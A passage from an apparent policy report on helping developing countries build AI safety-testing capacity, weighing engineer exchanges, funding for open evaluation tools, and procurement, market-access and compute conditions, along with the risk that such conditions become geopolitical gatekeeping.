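The programme could also fail if a visiting engineer does the work instead of teaching it. To check for this, the recipient and the engineer could separately run the next round of tests on the same model and compare results, as UNIDO's consultants did with refrigerator designs.

Exchanges are the hardest design to protect against dual use, because nobody can control everything an engineer says over three months. This is a minor concern when an engineer helps a maternal-health service in Kenya. But a visitor to an open-weight laboratory might learn or reveal trade secrets, so joint research at a university in a neutral country would be safer.

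### Open tools without a new body

Governments and companies could also give more money to the people who already maintain free tools. This is the quickest option and needs no treaty. Inspect, ROOST and the internet's technical standards bodies are precedents. A small grant could pay someone to translate Inspect's documentation, answer beginners' questions and fix broken tests.

UNCTAD suggests that developed countries share open-source AI tools and datasets to help meet their commitments under Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. That article requires developed countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest countries. Sharing could give those countries useful material, but a government might also claim credit for English-language code that was already free online.

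Open tools are most likely to fail through neglect, because a sponsor may lose interest and no one is responsible for languages with few paying customers. They also don't help with tests that are too dangerous to publish, and nobody can recall a harmful tool after its release. They are still a sensible foundation for the other designs, because visiting engineers and a testing service would both need software that recipients can keep using.

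### What could supply the missing incentive?

None of the five designs gives an unwilling developer much reason to take part. Governments could create an incentive through what they buy, what they allow companies to sell, and the computing power they subsidise.

Procurement rules are probably the easiest place to start. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer had tested it in its patients' languages and people had checked a sample of the grades. A developer that adopted the technique could then win a contract. The rule should come with free tests, because UNCTAD warns that small firms may lack the skills to comply with AI regulation or may have to divert money from innovation. Without that help, the ministry might buy from a large foreign company instead.

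Procurement has limited reach because many products have no government customers. Rules on market access could cover more of them. Ho and colleagues compare the idea to aviation, where states can refuse flights from countries that don't meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards. States could similarly restrict AI imports from countries without a recognised safety certificate.

Model weights are much harder to stop at a border than aircraft are. A government could enforce a sales rule against companies that host models or sell products, but not against everyone who downloads a model. Certifying whole countries would also punish a careful start-up for its government's failures. Certifying products would be fairer, though it would require many more tests.

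Conditions on subsidised computing would reach small teams more directly. According to UNCTAD, the UN Development Programme runs a six-month Compute Accelerator Programme that gives African AI developers cloud credits, access to graphics chips and technical training. A programme like this could require developers to run a basic safety test before releasing a model, and reserve some of the credits to pay for it. Recipients would lose little, and many would probably run a test they had been putting off. But Z.ai and Moonshot AI don't depend on such grants, so the condition wouldn't affect the most capable open-weight models.

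### When conditions become gatekeeping

The main objection to conditions on computing is that whoever sets them can decide who gets to build AI. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries host most of the cloud industry and the chip supply chain. This concentration makes the conditions easier to enforce, but it also lets those countries use safety as a pretext for holding back competitors.

The events of June 2026 make this fear reasonable. The EU had just negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Soon afterwards, the US export order described earlier led Anthropic to withdraw it. If a close partner's security agency can lose access this quickly, a start-up in Nairobi has little reason to trust a promise of computing power in return for good behaviour.

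The Multilateral Fund's money came with conditions, but developing countries had half the seats on its committee. An AI programme could give recipients the same share of the votes, publish its requirements in advance and let developers appeal. It could also accept test results from any accredited institute, so that no single country controlled the tests. Attaching conditions only to new benefits, such as grants and contracts, would be fairer than threatening access that developers already rely on.

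The drawback of these protections is that governments with different views on censorship or military AI may accept only weak conditions. Ho and colleagues observe that a club of like-minded countries can decide more easily but may struggle to persuade others to join. A club without China would have little direct influence over the most dangerous open-weight models. China's proposed export rules on hacking tools, or a large customer's refusal to buy an untested model, would probably have more effect on what Z.ai and Moonshot AI release.
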